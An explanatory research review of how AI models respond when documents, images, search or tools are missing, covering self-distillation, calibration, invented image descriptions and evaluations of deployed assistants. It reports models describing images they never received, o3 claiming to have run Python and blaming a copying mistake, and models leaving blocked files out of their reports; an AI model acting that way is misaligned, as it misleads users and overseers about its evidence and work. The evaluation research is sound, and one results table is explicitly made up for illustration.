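Under forward KL, the student ends up more uncertain than the teacher, as the proof requires, but less uncertain than it was before training. Its probability of saying "I don't know" falls from 60% to 1%. Averaging over contexts preserves uncertainty only where the contexts disagree. The two notes disagree about the year, but neither gives the teacher a reason to say "I don't know".

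Reverse KL favors words that are acceptable with either note, which makes "I don't know" slightly more likely here. But it can also make the student more certain than the teacher is with either note. Suppose that after "Varnholt was born in", the teacher splits its probability evenly between "1887" and "Germany" with one note, and between "1878" and "Germany" with the other. The student that minimizes reverse KL then outputs "Germany" almost every time.

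### Fewer words of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much doubt remains in practice. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 math problems that it solved at most half the time, and counted how often ten words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", appeared in its responses.

| Help in the input | Correct | Tokens per response | Words of doubt |
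|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| **A solution without its reasoning** | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| **A solution with its full reasoning** | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full reasoning in view, responses were about a seventh as long, and words of doubt fell from 14 to 4.7 per thousand tokens.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard math contest, fell only from 54.8% to 51.0% when it was trained on responses it had written without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them after being shown the full solution. The model had learned to write as if it already had the solution. Self-distillation with the full solution also lowered accuracy, by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on an easier contest.

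They tested whether losing the words of doubt was itself harmful by penalizing those ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. The penalty also made responses shorter, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which fine-tuning the same model on 800 of its own responses without expressions of doubt lowered its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 30%.

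Self-distillation doesn't always do this damage. On chemistry questions of six standard types, it made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt is most useful on problems unlike those in training, where the model is more likely to need to change its approach.

A model that writes "wait" in the middle of a math problem isn't necessarily being honest about what it knows. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the model expressed more doubt when it was more likely to be wrong.

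### Confidence without the evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They asked models to end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of its answers with 0.7 confidence are correct. They tried two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO. In SDFT, the teacher sees an example answer, while in SDPO it sees a correct solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The table shows mean confidence, with accuracy in brackets.

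| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B, science** | 89.7% (31.0%) | 97.2% (49.1%) | 93.5% (80.6%) |
| **Qwen3-8B, tool use** | 97.1% (64.7%) | 99.6% (67.6%) | 97.3% (66.2%) |
| **Olmo-3-7B, science** | 83.1% (33.8%) | 88.2% (45.2%) | 94.9% (63.0%) |
| **Olmo-3-7B, tool use** | 91.1% (54.4%) | 98.1% (67.6%) | 98.5% (68.0%) |

Self-distillation raised the models' confidence in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, but it raised their accuracy more, so the gap between the two shrank every time. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse, although the models were still badly overconfident in most cases after training.

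SDFT made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right in two of the four combinations of model and task, and a better guide in the other two. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one 39.6% of the time before SDFT and 8.5% of the time afterwards, presumably because almost every answer then had a confidence near 1.

The rise in stated confidence fits the example with the two notes. A teacher that sees the solution is nearly always right, so it states a confidence near 1 whatever the solution says, and averaging over solutions doesn't lower that confidence.

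To fix this, Zhang and colleagues replace the confidence expressed in the training text with the share of the student's own attempts that were correct. With SDFT on tool use, this changed Qwen3-8B's gap between confidence and accuracy from 32.0 points to −0.7, and accuracy rose by 3 points. On science questions, the model became underconfident by 11.8 points. The student can learn when to be unsure, but only if its training target reflects what it can do without the context.

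### Why theory and experiment seem to disagree

Hossain and colleagues' result might suggest that self-distillation makes a student more uncertain. In their own training runs with a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, entropy reached 0.70 with standard self-distillation but only 0.49 when they trained mostly on responses with correct answers, where the teacher's hidden solution makes less difference. However, they limited how much any one token could add to the loss, and that limit could also have pushed the student away from the teacher.

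Kim and colleagues found the opposite for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248. Entropy stayed at about 0.10 for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The drop doesn't contradict the proof, which compares the student with the teacher, not with the student before training. DeepSeek's entropy was 0.218 when it wrote with the solution in view, so the trained student was still slightly less certain than that.

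The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because the proof covers only forward KL. Zhang and colleagues used reverse KL, and Kim and colleagues trained with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric combination of the two directions. But direction can't be the whole explanation. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, compared the losses on the same data. They trained Qwen3-8B on one set of math problems and tested it on others:

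| Loss | Problems like those in training | Other math problems |
|---|---|---|
| **None (before training)** | 61.4% | 51.9% |
| **Forward KL** | 84.1% | 43.8% |
| **Reverse KL** | 81.8% | 44.4% |
| **Jensen–Shannon** | 80.7% | 51.8% |

Both directions of KL reduced accuracy on the other problems. Forward KL also concentrated the student's probability on the teacher's first choice where the original model had been unsure. Jukić and Titov sampled 16 answers to each of the other problems and found that as agreement among the answers rose above 60%, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 53% to 43%.

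Forward KL probably failed to preserve uncertainty here for two reasons. First, each solution belongs to a particular problem, so a student can partly learn these pairings instead of averaging over many solutions. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their result. Second, Jukić and Titov's teacher changed along with the student, so as the student became more confident, the teacher did too. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell more with a changing teacher than with a frozen one.

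Jukić and Titov reduced the teacher's influence on tokens to which the student gives low probability, and penalized the student for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. This raised accuracy on the other problems to 60.5%, so hiding the solution from the student doesn't have to make it worse at unfamiliar problems.

### Learning only where the teachers agree

Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026), in *GATES*, used documents as the privileged context. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer each math question eight times with the source document in its context. If at least four final answers agreed, they trained the student, which never saw the document, on the reasoning behind that answer. Otherwise, they skipped the question.

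The student's accuracy on 50 test questions rose from 46% to 62%, compared with 54% when it trained on all the answers. The difference between 62% and 54% is only four questions, but four public math tests gave a similar result, with averages of 35.4% and 31.1%. Part of the improvement over the original model may come from formatting, because the trained student more often ended with an answer that the scoring software could read.

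Stein and colleagues think the filter removes reasoning that works only with the document. A teacher can recover from a bad step by rereading the document, but the student can't. However, agreement among the teacher's answers doesn't show that the student could reach the same answer without the document. With Varnholt's note, all eight answers would probably be 1887, so the filter would keep an example that trains the student to state a year it hasn't learned.

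### Wrong solutions that teach almost as well

The privileged context doesn't have to be correct to help. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a larger model's solutions, comparing ones with correct and incorrect final answers to the same problems. On three math contests, Qwen3-4B improved by 1.95 points either way. On problems with images, a similar model improved by 3.7 points with correct solutions and 3.0 with incorrect ones.

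Radevski and colleagues found that right and wrong solutions pushed the student in nearly the same direction on most tokens. The final answer made up only 0.7% of the tokens in the text problems, and 69% of responses reached the length limit before giving one, so a wrong answer could do little harm. The wrong solutions were also probably close to correct, since the larger model had solved each of these problems at least once.

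Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* that the teacher may not need a solution. For students with 4 and 8 billion weights, a hint of about 18 tokens that named only the type of problem worked slightly better than a full solution of about 657 tokens. The privileged context in these studies seems to improve how the student reasons more than it adds to what the student knows. This improvement in reasoning is unlikely to carry over to birth years, because the student could learn only the wrong year from a note that gives it as 1901.

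Only Zhang and colleagues measured calibration. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy, words of doubt and entropy, while Jukić and Titov measured accuracy and how often answers agreed. The other four studies tested only accuracy, though Hossain and colleagues also tracked entropy during training. None of these experiments tested whether the student would decline a question it couldn't answer.

They also didn't count how often a student refers to a document or solution it doesn't have. Stein and colleagues evidently saw this as a risk, since they discarded any teacher response that explicitly mentioned the document.

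## Models trained with images and asked about missing ones

Few of the text experiments counted how often a model describes evidence it doesn't have, but researchers have counted this for images. Vision-language models are trained to answer questions about images, and those questions normally come with the image. If an image fails to upload, the model can report that it is missing or describe one anyway.

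### Descriptions of images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions cover 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, license plates and circuit diagrams. GPT-5 checked the responses, and a response counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

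The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, among the best at the time. On average, they confidently described the missing image over 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with anatomical details to match. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, with no image to read it from.

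The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models with a common evaluation prompt that tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. This instruction is meant to prevent unsupported statements, but it also implies that the model has been given an image. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did when accessed directly, until the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt.

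Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard image benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, although Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half on three of the benchmarks, judging by the paper's own counts. Some of this accuracy comes from lucky guesses, since most of the questions are multiple-choice or yes/no. The wording of a question can also reveal a lot about the answer. The team fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions, it beat all the leading image models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10%.

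These models score well on accuracy when the images are missing, but an honest model would have declined most of the questions and scored close to zero.

### Why an instruction to guess changes the answers

In another test, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On one of them, which covers 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in 5. This is surprising because the model had the same question and no image in both cases.

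Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question's text if told that the image is missing. Otherwise it answers as if it had the image, and so also draws on patterns it learned from similar questions in training. Consistent with this, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, probably because it made the prompt more like the model's training examples. A sentence about a missing image would make the prompt less like them. But they compared the two instructions on only one model and with one wording, so the explanation is tentative.

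The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times about each of five kinds of medical image that didn't exist. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses it invented, but it diagnosed diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt contributed to this by asking for a final diagnosis, and the training data probably did too, since people tend to publish medical images that show something wrong. A patient could be told they have skin cancer if their photo of a mole doesn't reach the model.

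Asadi and colleagues attribute the invented images to training on images and text together. But they tested finished models and didn't vary their training, so they can't prove the cause. They call for controlled training experiments.

### What the loss leaves open

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer both an argument about the cause and a training experiment. They start with how little a model may lose by ignoring images. Compared with the best possible model, one that predicts as well as it can from the question alone has an extra loss of

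I(answer; image | question) = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

which is the uncertainty about the answer that the image removes. Suppose the answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is "no" in 90% of the training examples, and the X-ray always settles the matter. Ignoring the X-ray then costs 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. The more predictable the answers are, the less training discourages a model from ignoring the image.

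The other part of the argument is about missing images. If every training question comes with the right image, the loss never depends on what the model would say without one. The model could decline, describe an invented image or answer at random, and its loss would be the same. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images v that are likely to accompany such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ_v P(answer | question, v) · P(v | question)

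This is the same kind of average as in Gao's argument about imitation, with the image in place of the facts the demonstrator had.

Suppose the question "What does this X-ray of my wrist show?" can come with only two images. In training, it came with an X-ray of a broken wrist 80% of the time and one of a healthy wrist 20% of the time.

| Response | Broken wrist (80%) | Healthy wrist (20%) | No image |
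|---|---|---|---|
| **"A fracture"** | 95% | 5% | 77% |
| **"No fracture"** | 5% | 95% | 23% |
| **"There is no image"** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 77% is 0.8 × 95% plus 0.2 × 5%. The model never mentions that the image is missing, because that would be the wrong response to either X-ray. It also reports a fracture most of the time, which would explain the tendency to report disease. Ahmed and colleagues simplify further by saying that the model answers as if it had the single most likely image. That would give 95% here instead of 77%, so the simplification works only when one image is far more likely than the others.

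However, the averaging is an assumption. The loss does not constrain how a model responds to a missing image, so it is equally compatible with a model that always declines to answer. Real models do sometimes say that the image is missing, perhaps because of other training data.

### Four images for every question

The remedy is to include examples with missing or wrong images in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues used 3,000 questions from ten areas, including radiology, documents, street scenes and video. Each question appeared four times, with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same area and an image from an unrelated area. They trained the model to give the usual answer when it had the right image and to decline to answer in the other three cases.

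Before this, they trained the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model to match each question with the right image out of five. On its own, that step didn't reduce invented evidence, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, it raised the rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

The rate here is the share of responses to blank or wrong images that answer as if the image supported the question. A response doesn't count if it points out the problem or describes what a wrong image shows. An automatic judge classified the responses. It caught nearly all the cases that human annotators identified, but about 40% of the responses it flagged were false alarms, so the true rates are probably lower.

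The researchers trained ten models, some of them with several random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. The rate of invented evidence fell in every run, from between 45.0% and 88.2% beforehand to between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. These are the averages for the four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Blank image: invented evidence** | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| **Unrelated image: invented evidence** | 23.7% | 3.5% |
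| **Similar wrong image: invented evidence** | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| **Right image: false declines** | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognize a black image without reading the question, but one patient's chest X-ray looks much like another's. The rate also fell on MMStar, a separate benchmark, from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

The training also caused false declines, where the model declines a question that came with the right image. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in the random seed, and the runs with the least invented evidence had the most false declines. The 2.9% came from a run with another model, InternVL3-8B. It falsely declined 44.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from declining more often whether or not the image is there, as it did with Trust-Align.

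Developers can adjust the balance between false declines and invented evidence after training. In one Qwen run, Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the token that begins a decline. On a separate set of questions, this cut false declines from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised invented evidence from 6.0% to 10.3%.

### Which examples taught the model to decline

To find out which training examples mattered, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets, leaving out the matching step. The middle columns give the rate of invented evidence for each kind of test image.

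| Training examples | Blank | Similar wrong image | Unrelated image | False declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (original model)** | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| **Right images only** | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| **Right and blank images** | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| **Right images and both kinds of wrong image** | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| **All four** | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
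| **Right images, with some unanswerable questions** | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

The prediction about honesty applies to training on only the right images, because every answer had its evidence in the input. After this training, the model invented evidence 96.4% of the time overall, up from 44.7% before. This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that such training makes a model honest when the context is missing.

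This doesn't show that the images caused the increase, though. Telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9% without any training. The fine-tuning answers seem to have been short, because a fully trained model replied "beer" to a question that the original had answered with a sentence about three bottles. Fine-tuning may therefore have mostly taught the model to answer briefly and leave out any remark about the image. A comparison model trained on the same questions and answers without images would help separate this effect from that of the images, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't train one.

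The last row of the table tests whether general practice in declining is enough to stop the model from inventing evidence. In this training, every question came with a genuine image, but some questions were unanswerable. The model was trained to decline those in the same way as before, but it still invented evidence 77.3% of the time overall. If it can recognize an unanswerable question from the wording, it can learn when to decline without checking the image.

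When each question is paired with four images, its wording doesn't determine whether the model should answer or decline. The correct response is an answer for one image and a decline for the other three, so a model that ignores the image can do no better than assign a 75% probability to declining. That leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, which only the image can remove. In the first formula, looking at the image is now worth at least 0.81 bits per example, however predictable the answers are.

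Training on questions that require looking at the image isn't enough either. The existing training set LRV-Instruction includes questions that mention things not in the picture, and the model has to reject the false premise. Training on it left the rate at 73.9%, presumably because the picture was always a proper one. How the researchers chose the wrong images or worded the declines made little difference. The rate was 5.8% with random wrong images and 5.5% with a single sentence for all declines, compared with 6.1% for the standard version.

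### Signals inside the model

A model may also ignore an image that is present, which is harder to detect from its answers. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights. They asked the models each question with and without its image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they assumed it hadn't used the image. If it said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they assumed it had used the image when it was present.

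They then reworded the questions slightly to find pairs about the same image where the model seemed to use the image for one wording but not the other. They tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, could distinguish the two. On radiology questions, where chance is 50%, the probe was 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that used only the response text. On a set of hard medical exam questions, the probe was only slightly more accurate than the text classifier for Ovis (68.0% against 66.7%).

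Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97% and 96% on the radiology questions. The labels also came from comparing the model's behavior with and without the image, which makes these scores less impressive.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model can ignore the real image either by answering from patterns in the text or by forming something like a false image internally and answering from that. The second would be close to the averaging that Ahmed and colleagues assume. The evidence is indirect. The probes worked best on the radiology questions, whose wording reveals little about the answer, so text patterns alone seem less likely to explain the answers there. But the researchers didn't test whether changing the activations changes the answers, and they describe the distinction as a hypothesis.

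### Newer models

Later models still have the problem. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models blank and wrong images as well as right ones. Their results imply that Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty for 76% of the blank and wrong images, Kimi K3 for 92% and GPT-5.4 for 97%. These figures are probably too high, because they would also include accurate descriptions of wrong images.

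The models were much better at recognizing blank or wrong images when asked to. When the prompt told them to first classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 15% of the blank and wrong images as related, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. So these models could often notice the problem but didn't when they were only asked the question.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory results and tested 28 models, including several released this fall. They counted how often a model said that the image was missing and withheld an answer:

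| Model | Missing image acknowledged | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.7** | 51.2% | 12.8% | 37.0% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 48.5% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 48.0% | 19.9% | 53.7% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | 8.8% | 24.5% | 44.2% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 3.0% | 20.9% | 30.6% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 0.8% | 31.4% | 54.9% |

The average over all 28 models was 9.2%. The other responses weren't all inventions, since the prompt asked for an answer, and a guess with a warning counted as one. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret because refusals for other reasons didn't count, and it refused 500 of the questions even when it had the images.

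OpenAI's models quickly got better at acknowledging missing images, from 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Their hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's factual questions also fell, but models that hallucinate less on those questions don't always acknowledge missing images more often. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on the factual questions, while its close relative Argon almost never acknowledged a missing image.

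### What carries over to missing text

If fine-tuning uses only examples with documents, the loss likewise doesn't measure how the model responds without one. But text questions without documents are still familiar to the model, because pretraining and most other fine-tuning data contain many of them. The argument about missing images applies most directly to requests that presuppose a document, such as "Summarize the attached report".

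The right response also differs between missing images and missing documents. Nobody can say what a missing X-ray shows, so a model can safely decline whenever the image is missing. But a model may still be able to answer correctly without documents, so applying the four-image method directly would train it to decline questions it could answer. The training target would also have to depend on what the model can answer without the documents, as it does in ERA.

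The image results suggest that a model that learns to decline when its documents are unhelpful might also decline when it has none. Training with wrong images but no blank ones reduced invented evidence on blank images from 72.4% to 21.8%, so the habit partly carried over. Training with blank images did not help with wrong ones. But a blank image is still an input, while a missing document may leave no trace in the prompt, so a text version of the experiment should include both irrelevant and missing documents.

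## What deployed assistants do when documents, search or tools are missing

Companies rarely publish enough about an assistant's training to explain why it behaves as it does when a search fails. Tests of the finished product can still show whether it declines, guesses or claims to have read something it never received, which users need to know whatever the cause.

### Insufficient documents and wrong answers

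*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that three leading models of the time declined fewer questions when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

That is an improvement if the documents contain the answer, but often they didn't. On Musique, a set of questions that each require combining two to four facts, the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, even a false one, so software can check sufficiency in a running product, where nobody knows the right answer yet. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the checking, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard examples.

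When the documents didn't contain enough information, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined to answer, especially on questions that required several facts. They also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Some of these correct answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and some were possible because the documents supplied the one fact the model lacked.

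Thakur and colleagues found the opposite with newer models, which correctly declined to answer far more often when given passages. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Every question Joren and colleagues asked has an answer, so a model can decline less often because the documents helped it answer. Thakur and colleagues counted correct declines only on questions that the documents couldn't answer.

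Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident. What role training plays is unknown, because nobody outside the companies can compare these models with versions trained without documents. In one experiment, the researchers did control the training, fine-tuning smaller models on data with some answers changed to "I don't know". The models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but they still answered wrongly more often than they declined.

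### Three products and one set of documents

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 factual questions, gave all the pages to each product, and asked every question three times. They also asked GPT-5.4 the same questions without any documents. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and declined questions.

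| System (underlying model) | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (GPT-5.4)** | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| **Google (Gemini 3 Flash)** | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| **CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6)** | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% |
| **No documents (GPT-5.4)** | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% |

The products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, so they differed mainly in how often they declined. The difference was largest on 18 questions whose web pages turned out not to contain the answer. Over three rounds, Google's product answered these questions 53 times out of 54, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9.

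Because the documents didn't support these answers, Do Rosario and colleagues count all of them as violations, even the correct ones. But 33 of the 53 answers from Google's product were correct, and an honest assistant can give an answer it knows, as long as it doesn't attribute the answer to the documents. The other 20 were wrong. A customer with private documents would probably see a higher share of errors, since the model can't have learned the contents of a private contract in pretraining, but the study didn't test this.

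Part of the difference may come from the search systems. Excluding the 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned nothing. Google's search attached passages to almost every question, so its model rarely received an empty result. Retrieving passages did not guarantee a right answer, since at least 98% of the wrong answers from these two products came with passages attached.

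The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though their own product didn't come first under their main scoring rule. They discovered after the test that only the other two products had instructions to decline when the documents lacked the answer. That makes the high rate for Google's product more striking, but it also means the decline rates aren't strictly comparable. Since the products differ in model, search and instructions, the study can't show whether training affected the results.

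### The same model with and without search

The OpenAI product and the version without documents both used GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, so comparing them shows how the same model behaves without search. Wrong answers rose from about 2 per hundred questions with search to 55 without it. Among questions the model didn't answer correctly, the share it declined fell from 63% with documents (3.3 out of 5.2 per hundred) to 22% without them (16.0 out of 71.4). The comparison isn't perfect, because the questions a model fails with documents are few and unusual, and the two versions had slightly different instructions. But it does show that a low error rate with search is a poor guide to how the assistant will behave when search is down.

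Developers sometimes publish tests of their models with and without tools. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, reports factual errors with web browsing on and off. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as the older o3 in both settings, so its advantage didn't depend on searching. But the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to any one part of their training.

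More recent system cards are harder to use as evidence of what assistants do when documents, search or tools are missing. The hallucinations chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one subsection, about conversations that users had flagged. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about its hallucination test and omits even the number of questions.

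### Code that never ran

An assistant can also claim to have done things it didn't do. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which describes tests of o3 without any tools. The model couldn't run code, but it often claimed that it had. In one conversation, it gave a number and said it had used Python to check that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model blamed a copying mistake.

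Transluce offered several hypotheses. Some apply to most language models, such as a habit of making things up left over from pretraining and a tendency to agree with the user. Another is that OpenAI may have trained o3 mostly with its tools switched on, which would make conversations without them unfamiliar. This would resemble context dependence, with a code tool in place of a document. It is consistent with OpenAI's system card, which describes o3 as searching the web and running Python as part of its reasoning.

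Two more hypotheses are specific to reasoning models. The first is that if reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, the model gets no reward for admitting that a tool is missing. The second is that the software removes the model's private reasoning after each reply, so when a user later asks how it got its answer, the model may invent a plausible explanation.

Transluce couldn't change how OpenAI had trained the model, so these remain hypotheses. A direct test would be to train two copies with the same rewards, one always with tools and one with tools missing in some tasks, and then ask both to run code without tools.

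OpenAI has disclosed some of the relevant training for GPT-5. It says it gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, including some where the search tool was disabled or returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This resembles adding examples with missing evidence to fine-tuning data. GPT-5 misreported broken tools less often than o3, but the comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of this training.

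OpenAI later saw GPT-5.1 Thinking use a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and added a test for this behavior. By October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed separate tests for a broken search tool and for "blocker deception", which concerns obstacles to a task.

### Obstacles left out of the report

An assistant can mislead its user without stating anything false. For example, if it can't open one of five files, it might summarize the other four and not mention the fifth. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards, notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI lists this among its main safety findings. On most alignment tests the new models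 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. The models could therefore report obstacles but often didn't unless told to, much like the image models that could recognize a wrong picture when asked. A developer who uses the same models outside Codex would have to write and test similar instructions. No published experiment links the omissions to a particular part of the training.

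### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions when they have no documents. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly and declined the rest. In late October, the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis has also listed Carbon at 4%, presumably with a different setting or version of the test, so small differences between models shouldn't count for much.

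These models differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning, rewards and effort setting, so the figures can't isolate the effect of training with context or show that Google does it better.

A low rate on this test also doesn't guarantee a low rate when other kinds of evidence are missing. Argon, for example, did poorly when images were missing. Someone choosing a model to work with documents therefore has to test it with documents, including bad ones.

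### A test plan for a clinic

Suppose a clinic wants to test an assistant that answers staff questions from the clinic's own documents. The staff write 100 test questions. Sixty are about local rules that appear only in those documents, such as how long the clinic keeps blood samples. For the other 40, the staff choose general medical questions that the model answers correctly ten times out of ten without documents, such as which deficiency causes scurvy.

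The assistant then gets every question under five conditions:

- **Right:** the search returns the passage with the answer.
- **Insufficient:** it returns a related passage without the answer.
- **Wrong:** it returns a passage with a different answer, from a document that bears another clinic's name.
- **Empty:** the search runs and finds nothing.
- **Failed:** the search returns an error.

The other clinic's name gives the assistant a reason to doubt the passage. Without one, repeating the wrong answer would be reasonable.

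With the right passage, the assistant should answer all 100 questions. In the other four conditions, it should answer the 40 general questions and decline the 60 local ones. The staff mark each response as correct, wrong or declined. They count claims of unseen evidence separately, such as "according to our storage protocol" when the assistant received no protocol, because a correct answer can include such a claim. In the failed condition, they should also note whether the assistant mentions the error, since an omission like those in GPT-6.2 wouldn't be counted as a false claim.

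These results are made up. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, the same penalty that Do Rosario and colleagues used. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence.

| Retrieval | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Claims of unseen evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 92 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| **Insufficient** | 38 | 22 | 40 | 9 | −50 |
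| **Wrong** | 30 | 55 | 15 | 2 | −190 |
| **Empty** | 39 | 11 | 50 | 14 | −5 |
| **Failed** | 36 | 34 | 30 | 31 | −100 |

The average of the five scores isn't very useful, because the conditions aren't equally common in practice. Suppose the clinic's logs show that 85% of searches return the right passage, 8% an insufficient one and 2% a wrong one, while 4% come back empty and 1% fail. Then the expected score per 100 questions is

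0.85 · 80 − 0.08 · 50 − 0.02 · 190 − 0.04 · 5 − 0.01 · 100 = 59

and the expected number of wrong answers is

0.85 · 3 + 0.08 · 22 + 0.02 · 55 + 0.04 · 11 + 0.01 · 34 = 6.2

Only 2.6 of those 6.2 wrong answers come from searches that worked. The 15% of searches that failed cause the rest, almost 60% of the errors, and a test that always supplies the right passage would not detect any of them.

One hundred questions are enough to find problems as large as these but not to rule out rare ones. Even if the assistant made no mistakes in one condition, its true error rate there could be as high as about 3%. With 18 questions, Do Rosario and colleagues couldn't distinguish a product that answered 4 from one that answered 3. If a program does the scoring, someone should check a sample by hand, especially the assistant's claims about evidence it hasn't seen.

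If the clinic fine-tunes its own model, it can also learn something about the cause by training a matched copy without the documents and testing it under the same five conditions.

### Telling the model that nothing was found

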